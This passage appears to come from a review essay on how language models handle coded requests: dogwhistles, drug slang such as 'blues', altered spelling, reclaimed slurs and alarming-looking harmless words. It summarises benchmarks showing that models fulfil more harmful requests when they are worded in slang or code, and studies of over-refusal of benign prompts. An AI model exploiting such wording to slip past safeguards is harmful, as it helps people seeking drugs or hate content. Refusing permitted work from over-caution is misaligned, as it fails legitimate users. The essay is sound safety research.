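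### The reasons for two scales

Liu and colleagues knew that the scales differed and defended the choice. A dogwhistle's harm may lie entirely in its second meaning, so a judge who ignored that meaning would miss what the test is meant to measure. Toxic terms are harmful on the surface, so they need no separate category for implicit harm. They argue that the totals are comparable because a score of 2 or more on either scale means that the model endorsed or promoted a harmful attitude.

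Part of this defence is sound. The extra level on the dogwhistle scale is not a problem, because both harmful levels count the same. The instructions for toxic terms are also broader than the label "explicit harm" suggests, since they cover text that justifies or normalises a harmful attitude as well as insults and threats.

The totals are hard to compare because the hidden meaning can turn an ordinary argument for a policy into a harmful answer, which doesn't happen with the toxic prompts. Nobody can write a conventional editorial in support of a slur, so a model asked for one has to refuse, discuss the word critically or write something offensive.

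Whether a model does worse on dogwhistle prompts than on toxic ones can depend on whether researchers count implicit harm, meaning text that is harmful only to a reader who knows the code. Liu and colleagues report that, for Llama-3.1-8B alone, 0.33% of answers to dogwhistle prompts were explicitly harmful, 16.45% were implicitly harmful, 59.21% were harmless and 24.01% were refusals. If only explicit harm counted, the dogwhistle rate would be far below the model's toxic rate of 5.80%, though that comparison isn't fair because the toxic rate includes milder endorsements.

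Agreement between Claude and human raters doesn't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues chose Claude as the judge because people agreed with its scores for 92.6% of 500 sampled answers, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5. But most answers were not harmful, and in a similar mix of prompts, a judge that never marked anything as harmful would be right about harmfulness nearly 90% of the time. If the raters followed the same instructions as Claude, their agreement shows that Claude applied those instructions as people would, but not whether the instructions suit an editorial on school choice.

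### How much of the gap ordinary phrases could explain

By a rough count, 40 of the 223 terms are everyday names for policies, institutions or political values. Liu and colleagues do not report harm rates by term, but some arithmetic shows how much those 40 could account for.

Suppose the other 183 terms were no riskier than the toxic ones, with a harm rate of 3.83%. To bring the overall average up to 16.70%, the 40 everyday phrases would need a harm rate of about 76%:

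(16.70 − 0.82 × 3.83) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 76

That is implausibly high for a set of prompts that includes neutral requests and requests to argue against the term. If Claude instead marked a third of the answers about everyday phrases as harmful, the remaining terms would still average about 13%. Policy phrases therefore probably explain only part of the gap, unless they made up most of the 36 terms the results seem to be based on.

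The rest of the list includes conspiracy theories about Jewish people, online labels for minorities, and a few slurs that hardly anyone would take as neutral. A model that writes a cheerful recruitment message for a community built around one of those has done something wrong, even if it doesn't know the term's full history. An extremist could post the message unchanged, and other members would understand it.

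DOGBENCH is therefore reasonable evidence that models will write favourably about many coded terms when a user asks them to. The comparisons within the dogwhistle prompts are more reliable than the comparison with toxic prompts, because they use one scale. However, the effect of supportive framing is partly a result of how the instructions define harm. They define it largely as endorsement, which is what a user requests by asking for an editorial in favour.

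The fourfold figure is much weaker evidence that models answer coded requests they would refuse in plain words. Liu and colleagues do not report refusal rates for toxic prompts. About 96% of those prompts led to no harmful answer, but the models could have refused most of them or mostly explained why a word is offensive. The models also never received the plain version of a coded request, such as one for an editorial supporting racial segregation in schools.

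### Whether larger models are less safe

Liu and colleagues tested two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. In both pairs, the larger model had the higher dogwhistle rate: 19.75% against 16.78% for Llama-3.1, and 15.99% against 15.09% for Qwen2.5. The researchers propose that a larger model is better at working out what a dogwhistle implies. Without safety training to match, it may then produce text that fits a hidden meaning a smaller model would have missed.

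If that is right, better decoding, which helps a moderator, would make a chatbot more dangerous until its developer also trained it to respond well to what it decodes. But the evidence is only two small differences. With about 1,800 prompts per model, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.9 points between two equally safe models. The Llama gap of almost three points is harder to dismiss as chance, though it is not overwhelming evidence.

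The increases also came from different types of prompt. The larger Llama's harm rate rose mostly on role play, from 15.66% to 23.34%, and fell slightly on opinion prompts. The larger Qwen's rose mostly on opinion prompts, from 8.59% to 13.16%, and fell slightly on humour. A general improvement in understanding dogwhistles should probably have had a more consistent effect.

Llama's results may have a simpler explanation in how often each model refused. The smaller model refused 39.16% of the role-play prompts, a far higher rate than for any other kind of prompt. If the larger model refused fewer of them, it would have had more chances to write something harmful, even if it understood the terms no better. Liu and colleagues do not give the larger model's refusal rate, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

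Liu and colleagues also use recognition to explain the opposite result, suggesting that Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest dogwhistle rates because they partly recognised the implicit harm and avoided it. Recognition may well make one model safer and another more harmful, because recognising a harmful request and refusing it may be separate processes. But Phi-4 could also have a low harm rate because it took the dogwhistles literally.

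One of the templates asks the model to explain the term's implicit meaning, so Liu and colleagues could have checked whether the explanations were correct. In the published results, they scored the answers only for harm. Six of the ten models gave no harmful answers to that template, and none gave harmful answers for more than two of what appear to be 36 terms.

### The same request in different words

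An older test, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), does keep the request constant. It contains 440 unsafe requests, along with versions of the same requests reworded in slang and other styles. For every version, the same judge, a small language model trained on human labels, decided whether the tested model did what the user asked or refused.

| Model | Unsafe requests fulfilled, original wording (%) | In slang (%) |
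|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 19 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68 | 68 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 14 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 56 |

Slang made GPT-4o about 1.4 times as likely to fulfil an unsafe request, which is a real weakness but far smaller than a fourfold increase. The larger Llama-3 model was affected more than the smaller one, as Liu and colleagues' explanation would predict. Three of the weaker models fulfilled fewer requests in slang, possibly because they understood them less well. *SORRY-Bench* also included requests so heavily disguised that most models could not read them. Compliance with these fell sharply because nonsense answers counted as refusals.

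The models are now old, and slang differs from cant because rewording a request in slang changes its tone but may leave the harmful aim obvious. The results show that wording can weaken a refusal, but not that hiding the meaning does. More recently, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) also found, in *Which Words a Model Fears*, that refusal in eight open models depends partly on individual words even when the request stays the same. They recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary.

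To follow that advice, DOGBENCH would need to compare each coded request with its plain version on the same scale, which CantCounter also did not do. The researchers would also ask each model, in a fresh conversation, what the term means. If a model explained the term correctly and refused the plain request but wrote harmful text in response to the coded one, that would be clear evidence for the view that the weakness lies in the response. If it could not explain the term, the problem would be decoding. Comparing a large and a small model only on terms that both can explain would likewise separate better understanding from greater willingness to answer.

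A model can reasonably refuse to argue for segregation and still agree to argue for vouchers, so a test of phrases such as "school choice" would first have to establish that the user means the phrase in its hostile sense. For example, the user could say in earlier messages that the aim is to keep Black children out of a school. A matching conversation about failing schools would show whether the model still helps people who mean the phrase in its ordinary sense.

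The judge, Claude, also needs a control. Researchers could give it an editorial in favour of smaller classes, attach an invented hidden meaning to "smaller classes" and see how often it calls the text harmful. If it often does, much of DOGBENCH's harm rate comes from the hidden meanings supplied to the judge. Researchers could run this test, and grade the explanations the ten models have already given of what the dogwhistles mean, without collecting new answers from the models.

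## Whether understanding a coded request makes a model refuse it

To refuse a coded request for the right reason, a model has to work out the hidden meaning and then decline to help. It can do either without the other, so there are four possible combinations. Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot where to get some "blues", meaning oxycodone, without going through the usual shops.

| | Refuses | Answers |
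|---|---|---|
| Understands | Declines to help find pills and warns about counterfeits | Suggests places to buy the pills |
| Misunderstands | Assumes the user wants pirated recordings and declines | Recommends a second-hand record fair |

A refusal rate, such as CantCounter's, doesn't distinguish between the two replies on the left, and a harm rate gives the reply about the record fair the same score as the warning.

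If every misreading leads to a harmless answer, a model's harm rate across all prompts is the product of two shares:

harm rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests it helps with

Suppose one model understands 20 of 100 coded requests and helps with half of those, while another understands 90 and helps with 10. Both have a harm rate of 10%. If the first model's developer then improves its vocabulary so that it also understands 90, and it still helps with half of the requests it understands, its harm rate rises to 45%, which could not have been predicted from the original 10% alone.

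Suggesting a record fair is harmless, but it isn't a safe response because the model hasn't refused to help the buyer find pills. If the buyer simply adds that they mean pills, the model may suggest where to find some. Someone in withdrawal who sent the same message would get no warning or mention of treatment.

Literal answers can also do harm. For example, a model that interprets "blues" as records might write a drug dealer's notice that blues will be available on Saturday. The formula above understates the harm in such cases.

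### Harmful requests in altered spelling

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, counted misreadings separately from refusals. For the study, a language model wrote 300 harmful requests in plain English, on subjects from cybercrime to harassment. Maddula changed the written form of each request in six ways, which gave 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five small open-weight models (two Gemma, two Llama and Mistral 7B) responded to every prompt, producing 10,500 responses.

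A much larger model then sorted most of the responses into four groups. "Harmful compliance" means the model understood the request and gave usable help. A "safe response" gives no such help, whether the model refuses, explains the danger or suggests something else. In a "comprehension failure", the model answers a different question or says that the text is unreadable. Responses that are empty or too garbled to judge are "indeterminate".

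The table groups the six alterations into four broad types. The rows for readable additions and heavy respelling each combine two of the six.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance (%) | Safe response (%) | Comprehension failure (%) | Indeterminate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Additions that leave the words readable | 18.7 | 80.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
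| Heavy respelling | 2.4 | 61.4 | 35.5 | 0.7 |
| Encoded text | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 1.3 |

The models gave the fewest harmful answers when the text was hardest to read, but they also gave fewer safe responses. They had given 343 harmful answers to plain requests, and Maddula checked how the same models responded to the same requests in encoded form. None of these cases produced a harmful answer, but the model failed to understand the request in 299 of them and responded safely in only 34. In one case, Mistral answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

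Mistral also shows that ranking models by harm rate can be misleading. It gave harmful help with 91% of the plain requests, far more than any other model in the test. On encoded requests, its harm rate was zero, slightly lower than the 0.7% for Gemma 2 9B, which gave the most safe responses overall. But Mistral misunderstood 97% of the encoded requests, while Gemma 2 responded safely to 83% of them.

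When Mistral understood a heavily respelled request, it usually still helped. Across the two kinds of heavy respelling, it failed to understand 501 of 600 requests and gave harmful answers to 61. Even if the other 38 responses were all safe, it helped with at least 62% of the 99 requests it understood. That is lower than its 91% on plain text, but much higher than its overall harm rate of 10% on the respelled requests.

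The other four models, by contrast, gave harmful help with about 6% of plain requests and fewer than 1% of heavily respelled ones. They handled most of the respelled requests safely. The odd spelling itself may have made them more likely to refuse. Some of these refusals may also have come from models that had not understood the request.

Maddula's four groups can't show whether understanding a coded request makes a model refuse it, because they don't match the four combinations of understanding the request or not and refusing it or not. A brief "I can't help with that" counts as a safe response whether or not the model understood. An automatic rule labelled 1,687 responses, about 16% of the total, as safe because they were brief refusals of this kind. This makes refusals based on a misreading hard to find in the results.

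The count of comprehension failures may also be too high. A human annotator checked 29 responses labelled as comprehension failures, all to heavily altered prompts, and agreed with 19 of the labels but judged six of the responses safe and two harmful. Maddula included no harmless requests in altered form, so the results can't show whether the models had more trouble with harmful text than with other text. All five models were small and compressed to run on a personal computer. The larger GPT-OSS-20B, which Maddula reports separately because some of its settings varied, misunderstood only 4% of prompts with one kind of heavy respelling.

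Altered spelling also differs from coded vocabulary. A model that reverses the alteration recovers the plain request, including the words its safety training taught it to refuse. A coded word such as "blues" can't be decoded from its spelling, and its ordinary appearance doesn't prompt a model to look for another meaning. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread coded terms, but separate labels for misreadings and refusals would be just as useful in a test of coded vocabulary.

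### Deflection in speech models

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, June 2026) applies a similar distinction to nine models that accept spoken requests. It labels each response a refusal, a "deflection" or a harmful answer. A deflection neither refuses nor addresses the request, and is usually off-topic. For example, a playlist would be a deflection if the user had asked for pills.

The researchers used a text-to-speech system to voice 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones in five European languages, along with versions that were harder to follow. The harmless requests matter because they show how much of a change in behaviour comes from difficulty in understanding. These are the averages for the nine models:

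| Spoken request | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary version | 16.4 | 2.0 |
| Harmful, hardest version without added obfuscation | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| Harmless, ordinary version | 70.9 | 4.6 |
| Harmless, hardest version without added obfuscation | 55.7 | 16.7 |

The models had more trouble understanding the harder versions, since they answered fewer harmless requests and deflected more. That alone should have made them answer fewer harmful requests too, but they answered more. The harder versions must therefore also have made the models less likely to refuse requests they still understood. In Maddula's results for heavy alterations, by contrast, misreading was so common that it hid any such effect.

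The model Voxtral is the clearest example of a model answering harmful requests that it probably understands. In the hardest version, it answered 68.5% of the harmless requests and 49.8% of the harmful ones. In a separate test, it answered 72.9% of spoken maths questions correctly, well above most of the other models. Since it understands speech this well, mishearing is unlikely to be the main reason it gives harmful answers.

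SALMoNN, an older open model, comes close to refusing without understanding. It could hardly transcribe speech and got only 2.2% of the maths questions right, yet it refused 72.0% of the ordinary harmful requests. It also refused 61.8% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals evidently had little to do with what the speaker asked for.

A deflection doesn't prove that a model misunderstood a request, because the model may have changed the subject to avoid a request it understood. The "deflection" label doesn't record the reason. The label is also hard to apply consistently. Two human annotators disagreed about 24 of 180 responses, and in 21 of those cases one labelled the response a deflection and the other labelled it a harmful answer. They never disagreed over whether a response was a refusal or a harmful answer.

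Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried telling the models to restate an unclear request in plain English and check what the speaker meant before answering. Voxtral's harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 21.8%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 7% to 69%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests rose only from 86.6% to 88.2%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from about 11% to 89.3%. Telling a model to work out what a request means can thus make it refuse more often without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

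### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The studies above infer what a model understood from what it wrote. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the internal activations of three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for every word or piece of a word in a prompt. The researchers recorded them at the last piece of the user's request and at the last piece of the whole input, which also includes the standard markers that show where the model's reply should begin.

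They first averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activations *h* for a new request by comparing them with the two averages:

score = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, answered harmless average)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means the new request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

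The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The harmful requests it answered mostly resembled other harmful requests at the end of the user's request, but resembled other answered requests by the end of the whole input. The harmless requests it refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that similarity at the first point mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and similarity at the second mainly reflects whether the model will refuse it.

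To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction for each. The "harmfulness direction" is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first point. The "refusal direction" is the difference between the average activations for refused and answered requests at the second. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. With the best choice of layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

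That experiment couldn't show whether the two directions do different things, because both led to refusals. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that made the model judge the request harmful would produce "Certainly", while one that only made it more likely to refuse would produce "No".

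When the harmfulness direction was added to a harmless request, the models began to switch their answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly changes how the model replies.

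A model can thus register that a request is harmful and still answer it, though how often this happens varies between models. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on harmful requests that each model had answered. It marked 93.9% of these requests as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. So in the two newer models, more than 40% of these failures looked like failures to register the harm at all, even though the requests were in plain words.

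If a model doesn't recognise the harm in a coded request, teaching it more of the vocabulary might help. If it recognises the harm but answers anyway, a glossary would add little, and its developer would have to make it more likely to refuse when it recognises harm, or use its internal harmfulness score as an extra check. That score might still work after some damage to the model's safeguards. When the researchers trained models further to comply with harmful requests, the models began to accept them, but their harmfulness scores barely changed.

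This work did not study coded vocabulary, and words with a double sense appear only in harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", although a strangle is an ordinary strategy in financial trading. Coded requests pose the opposite problem because they are dangerous but look innocent. A model that scores the trading question correctly might still give a low harmfulness score to a request for blues.

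Measuring that score for coded requests would help answer the question that DOGBENCH left open. A high score followed by a harmful answer would suggest that the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse, while a low score would suggest that it had not recognised the hidden meaning as harmful. Researchers would still need to ask the model what the term means, because it could detect that a message is suspicious without decoding it correctly. They would also need to test the method on larger models, and the detector can fail on kinds of request that its examples don't cover.

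Current models still have trouble with implied harm. In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026), four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, produced prejudiced content from prompts that only implied a stereotype.

### What developers tell models to do

OpenAI has moved away from making a model's response depend entirely on the user's intent. It used to train models to judge whether a request was safe, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this approach, in which OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions when a technical request was worded neutrally but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

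Their alternative, "safe completion", is to judge the answer instead. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, give only general information when details could be dangerous, and refuse with an explanation and an alternative when even partial help would be unsafe. During training, the reward for each answer is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user has made it clear that "blues" are pills and asks where to buy some. A list of sellers scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that also explains the danger of counterfeit pills and mentions treatment might earn 0.7. The helpfulness scores are only illustrative, but the reward favours refusals that include useful information over bare ones.

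Judging the answer should work better for drug slang than for dogwhistles. A list of places to buy oxycodone is recognisably unsafe even if the request used an innocent word, but a friendly post built around a dogwhistle can look as innocent as its prompt. The scoring system also has to recognise the code. If it interprets "blues" as music, it may give a playlist a high reward and train the model to keep answering literally.

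Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with this method. In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for clearly harmless or malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, though the two models differed in many other ways.

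Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic scores. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of answers from the controlled safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They also found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

Yuan and colleagues give no separate figures for slang or coded terms in their main results. They also had a model sort the prompts by intent from their wording alone, so it could easily have put a coded request into the harmless group. Safe completion helped with unclear prompts, which makes it promising for coded ones, but these results don't show that it works on them.

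Understanding the user still matters under this policy, because the model is supposed to refuse even general information it could otherwise give when someone clearly states an intention to cause harm. Decoding a single word may make an unclear request clear. Other researchers have kept refusal as the basic response and tried to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

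OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 version told models to follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). *Our Approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that OpenAI did not want its own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions a model obeys. Recognising a political dogwhistle would therefore not automatically be a reason to refuse. A model that knows the disputed history of "school choice" could still write an editorial in favour of it, unless something else put the request in a restricted category.

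OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should understand what people intend and value instead of following their words literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that models should use judgement when they don't fully understand, and that a new section covers the careful use of context. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

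For the message about blues, that could mean asking whether the user wants music or medication. But faithfulness to intent can't by itself produce a refusal, because the correct reading of the message is that the buyer wants illegal pills. The refusal has to come from another of the document's five values, minimising harm. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised document.

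Anthropic describes similar aims in the recent system cards it published with new models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. That could help with coded terms, whose meaning may become clear only after several messages. In September, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt, which a model receives before a conversation begins, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

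For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and a low rate of refusing benign ones. Together, these figures can reveal a model that refuses indiscriminately, as SALMoNN did. They are less useful for detecting a model that misses coded meanings, because such a model could answer harmless requests normally and reply to coded ones with playlists, which would presumably count as harmless responses.

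## What it costs to treat ambiguous words as coded

A model can miss fewer coded messages by flagging words with two senses more readily, but it will then raise more false alarms. A false alarm can mean a deleted post or a refused question for someone who used the word innocently. The number of false alarms depends partly on the model and partly on the base rate, the share of messages that are coded.

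### Rare meanings and false alarms

As an illustration, suppose 10,000 messages contain an ambiguous word and 50 of them are coded. A detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, which means it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent messages. It catches 45 of the 50 coded messages, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,950 innocent ones:

precision = 45 ÷ (45 + 99.5) ≈ 0.31

Innocent messages are 199 times as common as coded ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are wrong even though the detector handles 99% of innocent messages correctly. The base rate in this example is realistic, since about 0.5% of the "smack" tweets that Carpenter and colleagues collected were about opioids.

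The same detector looks much better where coded use is common:

| Coded messages in 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The last row might describe a drug forum. In practice the detector would probably do a little worse there, because innocent uses of the word would also appear among talk of drugs and look suspicious.

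When coded use is rare, better recall barely improves precision. If the detector in the example caught all 50 coded messages, its precision would rise only to 33%. To reach 90% precision at its current recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05%.

Flagging still saves a moderator a great deal of work, because they read 145 messages instead of 10,000 to find 45 coded ones. But a system that automatically deletes every flagged message also deletes messages from about 100 innocent people.

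### Coded complaints in restaurant reviews

Coded wording can also be harmless. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. One reviewer wrote "newspaper eat" in English. In Chinese this is *bao chi*, which sounds like a hurried *bu hao chi*, "not tasty". Chinese speakers can work this out, but a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation probably can't.

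The researchers first read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found only 19 with coded language, or 0.35%. To get enough examples for a test, they searched a much larger collection for known codes, added any new codes they found to their list, and searched again. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 (11.6%) are coded.

They then gave five models a definition and some examples of coded language, and asked whether each review contained any. The last column of the table shows each model's estimated precision at the natural rate of 0.35%, assuming its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

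| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated precision at 0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Gemini had the highest recall and Qwen the highest precision. Qwen missed more than half of the coded reviews, yet roughly nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong if coded reviews appeared at their natural rate. The estimates may be too pessimistic. Roughly 1,500 of the uncoded reviews are in the dataset because the search had picked them out as possible codes, and these probably caused more than their share of the false alarms.

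Even a correct flag would rarely identify anything a platform should remove. Coded reviews had lower star ratings on average, and Wan and colleagues suggest that customers hide complaints because they fear retaliation or social pressure. Other codes are only playful. The most frequent one is a cute respelling of a common grammatical word and appears 102 times. A system that treated coding itself as suspicious would delete playful reviews and honest warnings about bad food.

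Treating ambiguous words as coded might also penalise people who write in dialect. The annotators had to discuss several regional expressions that looked like codes, including a Beijing dialect term that they eventually ruled out. A model that doesn't know the dialect could easily flag that term as coded.

### Reclaimed slurs and guard models

Reclaimed slurs pose the reverse problem, because their best-known meaning is hostile but members of the targeted group also use them with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how moderation systems handle these words.

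Their dataset, IYKYK, has 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, women and gay men. It is unrelated to the study of extremist forums by de Kock and colleagues, which has the same name. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, and the rest were derogatory.

Chance and Chang tested four guard models: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They paired each with a related general-purpose model, usually the one it was built from. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on chatbot conversations.

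No system agreed well with the communities. Across the three slurs together, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of both uses.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its overall accuracy of 0.37 implies that it also flagged about nine in ten of the derogatory posts, so roughly 60% of the posts it flagged used the word in a reclaimed sense. However, its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

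As a group, the guard models did about as well as the general-purpose models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Omni-Moderation, and LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3.1 were almost level.

The errors fell unevenly on the three communities. The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on the one against Black people, for which nearly every kappa was below zero and the highest was 0.04. Black users who greet a friend with the word are therefore especially likely to have a post removed. Chance and Chang could not establish the cause but suggest that the training data, the annotations or the way people use the word online may be responsible.

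Telling a model about reclaimed use had mixed results. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 a system would get by calling every post reclaimed. The change also lowered ShieldGemma's scores for real abuse. For the slur against Black people, its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and by 0.13 for derogatory ones, so it barely got better at telling them apart.

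Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They used the answers annotators gave when told to suppose the author belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard and LlamaGuard received only the text. It is reasonable to be more suspicious of a slur from an unknown writer than of one from a member of the group. Nearly half of the posts come from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to improve hate speech detectors, so they may differ from ordinary posts. The general-purpose models are also old, and newer ones might do better.

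### Harmless questions with alarming words

Chatbots make a similar mistake when they refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, which is now usually called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this behaviour, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that closely resemble them. For example, a safe question about killing a Python process (a running program) has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person.

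The safe prompts come in ten types, with 25 of each. One type uses homonyms, words with both a safe and an unsafe meaning. When Röttger and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of Coke, it responded that it could not explain how to obtain illegal drugs.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused (%) | Partly refused (%) | Homonym prompts fully or partly refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 52 |
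| Llama 2 without it | 14.0 | 15.6 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. Mistral's results without a safety prompt show why the test also needs unsafe prompts. It answered nearly all the safe prompts but also complied with the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts.

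The homonyms in XSTest are easier than many coded terms because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. "A can of coke", for example, refers to the drink. A model could score perfectly on XSTest and still have no good way to handle "Where can I get some coke?", which could refer to the drink or the drug.

Newer models have almost stopped refusing the safe prompts in XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave these prompts to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2026, and the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

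FalseReject's prompts may be closer to the borderline, so some of those refusals are easier to defend. Developers have also had years to work on XSTest. According to Bocconi University, where several of XSTest's creators worked, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used it to evaluate their models. The low scores on XSTest may partly reflect developers' attention to that kind of prompt.

Models still respond very differently to specialist vocabulary. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The task stays the same, but the target is an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from a dangerous germ in the second, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under special security controls in the third. Nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. The model that refused 94.6% must have refused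 at least 84% of the tasks about ordinary human proteins, since these make up a third of the test.

Weidener and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model separated risky prompts from benign ones. They used Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, since it refused more benign prompts and was no better at detecting risky ones.

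### How suspicious a model should be

Instructions to be careful tend to have the same effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with 72 different system prompts, some of which stressed refusing and others answering. They separated two quantities from signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* is the share of safe ones it refuses, then

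*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

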